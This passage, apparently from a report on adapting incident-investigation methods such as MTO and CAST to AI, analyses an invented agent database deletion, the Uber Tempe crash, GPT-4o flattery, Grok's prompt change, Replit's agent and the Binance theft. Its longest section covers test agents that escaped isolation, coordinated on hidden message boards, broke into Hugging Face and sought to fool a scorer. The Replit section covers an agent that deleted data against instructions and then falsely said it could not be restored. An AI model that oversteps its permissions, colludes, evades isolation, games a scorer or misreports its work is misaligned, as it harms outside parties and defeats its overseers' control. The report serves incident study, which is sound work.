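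| 8 March | Lab testers | They skip the tests of destructive commands | Organisational: two people have to do work planned for five |
| 2 April | Travel company's IT manager | She turns off human approval for deletions | Human: developers are tired of approving 200 requests a day. Technical: the tool treats a temporary file and a customer database alike |
| 20 April | Travel company | It switches the agent to the new model | Organisational: nobody has to test the agent again after a switch |
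| 6 May, 16:40 | Developer | He asks the agent to "clear out the old bookings" and gives it an administrator's password | Human: he knows which bookings he means and doesn't notice the ambiguity. Technical: there is no account with narrower access |
| 16:43 | Agent | It starts deleting tables of past bookings that customers still use | Technical: the live tables have "old" in their names, and training may have discouraged questions. Organisational: the skipped tests and missing approval |
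| 16:50 | Engineer | He notices the deletions but does not stop the agent | Organisational: he thinks only the IT manager may do so |
| 17:05 | Agent | It finishes, having deleted eleven tables | Technical: nothing limits how much it can delete |

The column for who acted comes from STEP and helps show parallel events, which MTO does poorly. With several agents, each would need its own row on a wall chart. The timescale is awkward because the managers' decisions took weeks and the agent's took seconds. A team could draw the last half-hour on a separate, enlarged chart, but should keep the March decisions on the main one. If the timeline began when the developer typed his request, the lab would not appear on it.

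The team should also secure evidence faster than it would after an incident at a chemical plant. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a web page whose hidden instructions diverted an agent may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone looks.

### Comparing versions, prompts, tools and permissions

Change analysis may work better for agents than for people. The travel company can list exactly how the agent in May differed from the one in March: a new model, a shorter system prompt that no longer included "ask if unsure", a new tool for direct access to the database, and wider permissions. Nobody could make such a list for a technician. If the company and the lab have kept the old versions, the team can restore one and see what changes.

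The GPT-4o update suggests that checking one change at a time is not enough. A new model and a new prompt might each be safe when introduced alone but dangerous together. Four changes that can each be present or absent give 16 combinations. Testing all of them is feasible for software, though expensive if each takes many runs. A team with less time could start with the combinations that were in use on different dates.

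The comparison should also cover the organisation. In March, a developer approved each deletion, and the lab had planned for five testers. Version histories will not show changes to either arrangement, so the team has to interview people and read minutes. As at the chemical plant, the IT manager may have felt safe turning off approval because she assumed the lab had tested for destructive commands. The lab's managers may have dropped those tests because they assumed customers kept approval on.

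### Barriers around an agent

For barrier analysis, the team can use the same scale of status as before.

| Barrier | What happened in the invented case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ask before destructive actions | The agent did not ask | Used but ineffective |
| Isolation, with the agent working on a copy of the database | The company had not set up a copy | Not in place |
| Monitoring | An alert went to a mailbox that nobody was reading | In place but not used |
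| Human approval | The IT manager had turned it off | Not in place |
| Authority to stop a run | The engineer had it but did not know | In place but not used |
| Backup | The company recovered all but six hours of bookings | Effective |

Unlike most barriers, training also appears among the causes, so the team should decide early where to record it. A reasonable rule is to count training as a barrier only if the lab meant it to prevent the action in question and had tested whether it did. Otherwise, training would count as a barrier in every incident just because the model "was trained to be safe".

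Unlike a pump, some agents can look for ways around a barrier, as the models in the Hugging Face incident did. Investigators therefore need to ask whether isolation and monitoring worked as designed, and whether the designers had considered an agent that would try to defeat them. They should also check whether the barriers were independent. If a second copy of the same model monitors the agent, both may misread the same table name, just as one surge disabled two of the battery-backed systems at Forsmark.

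The authority to stop a run is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace when nobody uses it. The team should find out who could have stopped the agent, whether they knew they could, how quickly they could have done it, and what they expected to happen to them if it was a false alarm.

### Where an agent differs from a human operator

The same input can lead to different actions. A model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) notes that even at a temperature of zero, differences in hardware and arithmetic can change the output. So the travel company might repeat the developer's request and find that the agent does nothing wrong.

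*Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter on investigating failures in complex technology, uses counterfactual reasoning to separate causes from other influences. With an agent, "would this have happened anyway?" often has no yes-or-no answer, but investigators can ask how often it would have happened. If the agent deletes live tables in 20 per cent of runs, but in only 1 per cent once someone has renamed them, the names were an important contributing factor. Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance of something that happens in 2 per cent of runs, a team needs about 150 runs. People are unpredictable too, and investigators can't repeat a technician's decision 150 times under the same conditions, so the agent is probably easier to study in this respect.

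One model also runs in many copies, so a flaw in it can cause harm wherever it is used, while a technician with a wrong idea about valves endangers one plant. A model that makes a certain mistake once in 100,000 tasks and performs two million tasks a day will make it about 20 times a day. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count such a failure as one incident or many. For finding causes, it makes sense to open one investigation into the model and shorter ones into the places where it did harm, because each deployer may have had different barriers. The other copies also provide useful evidence. At Hammerfest, nobody could say how often operators had heated a stopped turbine without damage. A lab could search its logs for similar requests that ended well, which would help correct for hindsight.

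Copies that work together are harder to investigate. Barrett and colleagues left systems with several agents out of their analysis. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records that would let investigators attribute an outcome to particular agents when several with different owners were involved. Such records could show which agent did what, but investigators would still have to find out why.

The effects of training are poorly understood, so investigators often cannot trace the chain of causes beyond the point where it reaches the lab. Ezell and colleagues note that the reason for GPT-4o's flattery was not obvious even to OpenAI. Investigators can partly address this problem by comparing versions from before and after a change in training, and by recording how sure they are. Sidhu and colleagues describe a scheme in which each label for an AI incident's cause includes the word "known" or "potential".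 Investigators can also examine the organisation without resolving the scientific question, as the Hammerfest investigators did with the earlier reports of melted filters. A team may never learn why training produced a habit, but it can still find out who at the lab saw signs of the habit before release and what they did about it.

An agent's account of its reasons is weak evidence of why it acted. The chain of thought may be incomplete or misleading, but unlike an interview, it is produced before anyone knows the outcome. An explanation requested afterwards is weaker evidence, because the model may be making up a plausible story from the transcript. The Norwegian rule against drawing conclusions from witness statements alone applies even more strongly here. Investigators should use both kinds of account as sources of hypotheses, and check them against the agent's actions and new runs.

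### Fault trees and machine-made lists of causes

Other researchers have tried different tools from safety science on AI incidents. A fault tree starts with the harm and traces its causes backwards, joining them with AND where all are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. In the travel company's case, the loss required a mistaken deletion AND an administrator's password AND no approval. Analysts call this a minimal cut set, meaning a combination that causes the harm but would not if any one part were missing.

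Analysts who know the probabilities can calculate the risk. Suppose the agent attempts a wrong deletion in one job in 1,000, has an administrator's password in one in 10, and works without approval in half. If these are independent, the company should lose data in one job in 20,000. But the same impatient managers may both hand out passwords and turn off approval. If approval is always off when the agent has the password, the figure doubles to one in 10,000. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that experts often dispute the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios as well as the numbers. An investigator has an easier task than a forecaster, because the incident has already shown at least one path through the tree.

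In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) used language models to read incident reports and infer possible causes, an approach that could cover far more cases than human analysts. MIT's AI Incident Tracker now lists possible causes identified by a model for cases in the AI Incident Database. The main limit of this approach is its source material. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) observe that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents, and they had experts infer likely technical causes from public accounts. A language model reading the same accounts cannot identify a staffing decision that they leave out, so these lists are better for choosing what to investigate than for reaching conclusions.

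### Control-based analysis of AI and security incidents

STAMP, which treats accidents as failures of control, has attracted more interest. Analysts use one of its offshoots, STPA, to look for hazards in advance and another, CAST, to examine accidents afterwards. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI because they thought existing analyses examined data and models in isolation and overlooked the interactions between components and the company's development process.

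*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) reviewed 100 cases from the AI Incident Database and found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards, none of them specific to AI. The most common losses were deaths, injuries and damage to property. These findings suggest that investigators need new ways of explaining AI incidents more than new categories of harm.

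They also examined in detail a health system that used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It enrolled those with the highest risk scores automatically and referred the next group to doctors. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients, so the algorithm probably underestimated the needs of other Black patients who were left out. Its developers had trained it to predict future costs from insurance claims, but some groups use less care than they need.

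Walsh and Schulker examined the choice of data, which a purely technical inquiry would have blamed, and also asked why each group had acted as it did. The engineers knew little about the medical and social context. The administrators approved a model whose workings they could not see. The doctors trusted it and showed a similar bias in their own assignments. Nobody received information about how well it worked in practice. The recommendations included a different measure of need, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and a panel with medical expertise to review the design. The case covers people, technology and organisation much as MTO would, and it shows that human approval is a poor barrier when the approver makes the same error as the model. But the algorithm only produced scores, so the case does not test the method on an agent that takes a series of actions.

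Cybersecurity offers a closer parallel, because attackers look for ways around barriers. *Learning from safety science* (Ebert, Schaltegger and colleagues, 2023) argues that organisations tend to blame breaches on a skilled attacker or an employee's "bad click", and then fix only what that explanation covers. It cites *A Systematic Analysis of the Capital One Data Breach* (Khan, Kabanov and colleagues, 2023), which used public information and found flaws in management and across the organisation, as well as a misconfigured firewall.

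The 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which affected 148 million people, is the best example. *A Systematic Study of the Control Failures in the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident* (Kabanov and Madnick, 2020) notes that official investigators reviewed over 45,000 pages of documents, but that their reports focused on what had happened rather than why. The usual explanation is that Equifax failed to repair a known weakness in its software. The US government had published a warning about it on 8 March, and the attack began on 13 May. But the attackers then went undetected for 78 days, partly because the device that inspected encrypted traffic could not work properly without a certificate that had expired the previous November. Staff found the attack soon after they renewed the certificate. *Applying the Lessons from the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident* (Kabanov and Madnick, 2021) counts 19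 systemic failures at four levels of the company's control structure.

Kabanov and Madnick had to modify CAST because its designers meant it for accidents, and attacks are deliberate. Investigators would need a similar change to study an agent that defeats its controls. Kabanov and Madnick also cite evidence that their version gives better results than fault trees and other standard methods, but that evidence comes from an earlier study that Madnick co-wrote when proposing the method. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) still lists whether STAMP's usefulness extends to AI as an open question, and calls for studies of how such methods perform inside the organisations that use them.

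## Incidents in released products

The fullest independent inquiry into a deployed automated system predates AI agents. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report 20 months later. Uber was running the car in ordinary traffic but was not yet selling the system. In the later incidents below, customers or employees were using the systems, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

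### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected the woman, and it hit her at 39 mph.

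| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
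| 1.5 | She is "unknown" again and partly in the car's path, so the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is a "bicycle" fully in the car's path. There is no longer room to steer around her, and the software holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The sensors had detected the woman early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet the company trained its operators for this situation with motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

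Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software waited in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If the car still could not avoid the collision within that limit after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The worry was reasonable, since another vehicle had run into the back of the car in 25 of the 37 earlier incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, although the NTSB did not link these to false alarms. But the design relied on the operator to handle emergencies and did not alert her when the delay began.

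The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies thought the two sets of radar might interfere, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from that result and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research organisation repeated the scenario on a test track and found that the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably.

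### The operator, the company and the state

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but the tablet's records showed no such activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed.

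The investigators also asked why she had stopped paying attention. They cite research on automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. She therefore had no colleague beside her who might have noticed the pedestrian or objected to the phone.

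Uber already had evidence that phones were a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using them, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It usually checked recordings from its in-car cameras only after someone had reported a possible breach, so it probably missed others. When 18 people make the same mistake in under a year, the cause is probably the job itself, but Uber dealt with each operator individually, much as the invented chemical plant might have sent its technician on a refresher course. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

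The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no experience in safety management.

Since 2015, Arizona had required only that someone inside or outside a test car could direct it if necessary. An order issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside, but Uber did not have to submit anything because its cars had an operator. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB reported in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had. The federal regulator invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California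 alone.

The findings cover all three kinds of cause.

| Kind of cause | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Human | The operator was watching her phone. The pedestrian crossed at night, away from a crosswalk, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood |
| Technical | The software lost track of the pedestrian whenever it reclassified her and would not brake hard to soften a collision. Volvo's automatic braking was off |
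| Organisational | Uber removed the second operator, seldom checked the recordings and managed risk poorly. Arizona did not review safety plans before testing began |

Some findings fit in more than one row. Uber had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's automatic braking, but by the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. Because Uber solved the problem in at most nine months, leaving the braking off was also a decision about what to finish before testing on public roads.

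The NTSB gives the "probable cause" of the Uber crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It lists Uber's failings only as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's weak oversight, so anyone who reads only the probable cause will think mainly of a distracted driver. The NTSB's own evidence doesn't clearly support ranking the operator's failure above the other factors. The pedestrian would probably have survived if the operator had been watching, or if Volvo's automatic braking had been on. The NTSB also concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation, so a design that depended on one person doing it for hours was likely to fail eventually.

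The recommendations show the inquiry's scope more clearly. The board addressed only one of the six to Uber, asking it to finish setting up a safety management system. In the other five, it asked the federal regulator, Arizona and an association of state licensing authorities to bring about proper reviews of automated-vehicle testing.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI finished releasing the overly flattering GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025), a software developer, called that account "relatively thin" but compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good report on a service outage.

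The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the update felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody explicitly reported. The release process had no test for flattery, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

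The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It released the update, and now calls that the wrong decision. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so testers who disliked the model's personality had no formal way to stop the release. OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block future releases, even when the evidence is hard to measure.

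The trial with users was also a weaker barrier than it looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users would be likely to do well in it.

In hindsight, the testers' comments look more significant than they may have seemed at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If testers had said that every update felt slightly off, the comment would have been a poor reason to delay this one. It is unclear from the account how often they made such comments.

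It also leaves out who made the decision, whether there was a deadline, what the testers could have done if they disagreed, and why the work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted, since its published guidelines had a whole section against flattery. An MTO team would want to know who was responsible for checking a new model against those guidelines and whether that person could have delayed the release.

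### The change to Grok's prompt

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt used on the social network X by Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the change was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and bypassed the existing review of prompt changes.

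xAI's statement attributes the incident to someone who broke the rules. But that person could change the live prompt without anyone else's approval, so review was required by policy but not enforced technically. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without approval. It also began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could notice changes.

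These are sensible remedies, but xAI should probably have introduced them sooner. The Decoder (2025) points out that the company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. An investigator would ask what xAI changed after that incident and why it was not enough. xAI did not name the person, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI doesn't need to identify anyone publicly, but outsiders can't judge the remedies without knowing how many people had this access and how the person got around the review.

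### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had been working with the agent for nine days when it deleted a database of executive contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* ("When AI deletes your database"), a blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so nothing was supposed to change. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him proposed changes before making them.

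The agent's action and its permissions need separate explanations. It deleted data despite instructions not to change anything, which may have been caused by the model or by how Replit's software passed on the instructions. But it could delete the data only because it had access to the live database while working on a development version. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, focused on the access, writing that such a deletion "should never be possible". The freeze was only a written instruction to the agent, so nothing enforced it when the agent didn't comply.

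According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its system for restoring data, and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases should help regardless of why the agent disobeyed, but it does not explain the disobedience. The same agent might ignore an instruction where there is no such barrier, for example when sending emails.

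The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which was untrue. Fortune reports that he recovered it himself, while the interview credits Replit. Lemkin thought that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A made-up answer would be a problem with the model, while a lack of knowledge might be fixed just by giving the agent better information about the tool. SFist's headline said that the agent panicked and then hallucinated a cover-up, which assumes a motive, but the evidence established only that the statement was false.

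Masad offered Lemkin a refund and, as NDTV reports, promised a postmortem to find out what had happened. To be a full MTO analysis, the postmortem would also have to cover why Replit had released an agent with this access and whether anyone there had warned against it. Lemkin's part is relevant too, because Replit sells to people who may not know that a development database and a live one should be separate.

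### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report, which traces the attack back five months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team downloads a compromised developer tool. Binance detects it, replaces his computer and resets his credentials, but the attackers have already learned what he does and who his colleagues are |
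| September | A fake recruiter contacts a second engineer, who is looking for a new job. After several interviews, he downloads a coding test that contains malware |
| 20 October | The attackers use his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers |
| 29 October | They use stolen credentials to run a malicious script on the service that approves transfers, and within four minutes they empty five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, before moving on to others |

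It is hard to say how much the AI mattered. Constantin mentions experts who warn that such groups may be using AI to carry out thefts, but the only AI in the published timeline is Binance's own tool, which helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to the systems they needed. Without it they would have needed another route, and after five months of preparation they might well have found one. "Contributing factor" is a safer description than "cause", at least until investigators establish what the tool could reach and what other routes were open.

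According to an earlier article on LCX, Binance had run simulated attacks on its staff for three to four years, including one with fake recruiters. The second engineer was still deceived, possibly because people looking for another job are unlikely to ask their employer's security team to check a file from a recruiter. More training would not remove that reluctance, but allowing only approved software on computers with access to the wallets might make it matter less.

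Binance's response in June also dealt better with the infected computer than with what the attackers had learned from it. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials after the theft. It is also investing more in AI-based detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. These measures should make a similar attack harder. An MTO team would also ask who had approved the AI tool's access, and whether anyone had considered what an intruder could do with it.

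### Independent and company accounts

The companies explain the technical causes fairly well and say much less about the organisation.

| Account | Human causes | Technical causes | Organisational causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB on Tempe | The operator's attention, the pedestrian's actions | Detection, braking, disabled safety systems | Staffing, supervision, safety management, state and federal oversight |
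| OpenAI on GPT-4o | How it weighed testers' impressions | Training signals, missing tests | The release decision, but not who made it or under what pressure |
| xAI on Grok | A breach of policy by an unnamed person | The altered prompt | A circumvented review, but little about how |
| Replit's chief executive on the deletion | Little | Access to live data, recovery | Little about why the agent had that access |
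| Binance on the theft | Two deceived engineers | Malware, stolen credentials, the AI tool | The response to the first infection |

This fits Hopkins's observation that parties often choose the causes they can most easily control. A company can separate two databases quickly, but changing how it decides what to release takes longer and may embarrass senior staff. OpenAI went furthest in acknowledging organisational causes, since it described a decision by its own management and admitted it was wrong.

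Independence only partly explains the difference. The NTSB had much more time, specialist investigators and a death to explain, while OpenAI published its second account a week after the release. The board also depended on Uber for much of its data, but it checked the operator's statement against the tablet and her streaming records, and Uber's speed data against Volvo's. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check what its testers said before the release.

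Even the NTSB did not fully explain every decision. It recorded Uber's explanation that using one operator per car allowed it to run more cars, but said little about why the company wanted more cars so quickly. It also described a brick pattern on the central reservation that looked like a footpath leading to the place where the woman crossed. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash, but the board did not mention the pattern in its findings.

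Companies can find organisational causes of their own incidents. After the crash, Uber carried out an internal review and commissioned an external one, which recommended having senior managers for safety and making unannounced checks on operators. Uber then set up a separate safety department and went back to two people per car. But it did all this after a death and during a federal investigation, so its reviews are weak evidence of what a company would look for without that pressure.

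## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test case

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to obtain a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers.

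Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied how the agents behaved and reasoned, but the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response to the incident. OpenAI's technical report describes the models and the security failures in detail, but leaves many of the organisational questions to a separate review that was still under way in late August. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. None of these was an MTO investigation, and a team using them to conduct one could explain the technical causes much more fully than the human and organisational ones.

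### Decisions from May to July

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI, and the approval to restart comes from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date | Event or decision | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| From 8 May | In training, agents with tasks they cannot complete look for ways around their restrictions. They begin leaving one another notes in a service that supplies software packages | Whether anyone reviewed these runs at the time |
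| Late May | Agents reach the internet. An internal team sees an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access | Which team it was and whom it told |
| 27 June | A security tool reports suspicious network activity. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop | Why they thought so |
| 4–5 July | The package service fails under the agents' activity. Responders find that agents have taken control of it, and shut it down | Whether they looked at the alert of 27 June |
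| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart of the tests, using a rebuilt service | Who approved it, and on what conditions |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Whether anyone could have seen this at the time |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | Why many of the agents had already stopped on 12 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | Whether anyone at OpenAI suspected its own tests |
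| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to ExploitGym, and they begin stopping the runs | Why this took five and a half hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and notifies the company | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident | |

Between 7 and 19 July, OpenAI staff made no recorded decision about the agents' conduct. An inquiry that started with the break-in would therefore have little to examine except the models. The most important decisions came earlier, on 27 June and 7 July, and perhaps in late May, when somebody saw the behaviour but this did not lead to a wider response.

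OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face through an alert on 19 July about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. When staff followed up the alert, they found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and the two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident. Without the attack on its own systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out about the break-in.

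The alert of 27 June, the outage, the start of the break-in and the alert of 19 July all fell on weekends, and one of those dates, 4 July, is also a public holiday in the United States. OpenAI does not discuss staffing, so it is unclear whether the timing mattered. Hugging Face says the attackers spread through its systems over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. An investigator would ask OpenAI who was on duty on the four dates and how much experience they had with agents.

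### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Many of the agents had tasks that they probably could not complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30 to 40 per cent. A task is "impossible" if an agent can't obtain the flag through the intended weakness. If both figures are right, models had solved some of the impossible tasks in other ways, which would have been a sign of cheating before the incident.

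An agent given an unsolvable task can report that it is stuck instead of breaking in, but these agents seldom did so. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent, and it let some agents reason far more than its products allow. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to try ways around its restrictions and end up on the message board.

Training had also rewarded similar conduct. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. When OpenAI searched old training records, it found that this kind of cheating had become more frequent during a run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. That caution seems right, since nobody has trained the same model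 without those rewards for comparison.

The two investigations differ on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that they did so to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. But the agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they already had, and the break-in gained them nothing. OpenAI's August account mentions the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer, but still describes the search for solutions as a primary driver.

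The remedy depends partly on the explanation. Keeping solutions off the internet would do little to stop agents that already have the answer from hiding how they got it. Rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is impossible should help whichever explanation is right.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and then joined it. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent, which had no authority to do so, gave it permission. A few agents refused, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 active on the board during the main attack joined in. OpenAI thinks the cooperation began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. If so, investigators should trace the causes past the agents' actions to a choice about training.

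OpenAI had also given many separate runs the same login for the package service. In May the agents used that login to leave notes, which required no hacking, and in June they used it as the first step towards administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs on 5 and 6 July, so it probably contributed only indirectly to the later break-in. The research model was in training while the first message board existed, and could have learned from it that such a board was possible.

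### What people at OpenAI knew

The Norwegian human factors guide starts with what people did. On 27 June, the on-call staff traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and established that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They then advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI does not explain how the responders understood the situation. Most likely, they took the hacking as a sign that the test was working, because ExploitGym tells models to hack. Hammerfest's operators reasoned similarly when they ignored messages from a detector on a turbine that was not running. To judge the decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many earlier alerts had come from hacking tests and turned out to be harmless. If there had been dozens, most responders would probably have given the same advice.

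By the end of June, at least two groups had seen agents communicating when they should have been isolated, but the leaders responsible for responding to the 5 July outage did not know about the board or grasp what it meant. Their staff treated the matter as a security breach. They removed the login, blocked the flaws they had found, rebuilt the service and told its supplier. These were sensible steps, but they did not address why agents on separate tasks were working together or why they were trying to reach the internet. Somebody who knew about both the May observation and the June alert might have asked those questions.

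OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the service. The earliest agents that Wijk and colleagues could trace began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and according to OpenAI's timeline, agents had regained internet access at 00:06. An MTO team would most want to examine the decision to restart. It would ask whether there was a deadline for the results, and whether anyone objected or asked for evidence that the isolation now worked.

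OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August, and they differ slightly on the warnings. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it uses "should" instead of "could". By using "should", OpenAI accepts that a person or procedure fell short. It also acknowledges in the post that weaknesses in escalating the warnings contributed to the incident.

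| Kind | Cause | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Unsolvable tasks led agents to look for other routes | Stated by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues |
| Technical | The research model was persistent and had a very large budget for reasoning | Stated |
| Technical | Training rewarded cheating and unauthorised cooperation | Stated, but how much it contributed is unknown |
| Technical | Many runs shared one login | Stated for the June compromise, inferred for July |
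| Technical | The package service and Hugging Face's systems had undiscovered flaws | Stated |
| Human | On-call staff judged on 27 June that the run could continue | Stated, but their reasons are unknown |
| Human | They took the activity for a normal part of a hacking test | Inferred |
| Human | Whoever approved the restart thought the repairs were enough | Inferred |
| Organisational | Warnings did not reach the leaders of the July response | Stated, but the reason is unknown |
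| Organisational | Monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover these tests | Stated, but who decided this is unknown |
| Organisational | Staff lacked clear rules on who could halt or restart a run | Inferred from OpenAI's later promise to write them |
| Organisational | Managers were under pressure to finish the tests | Unknown |

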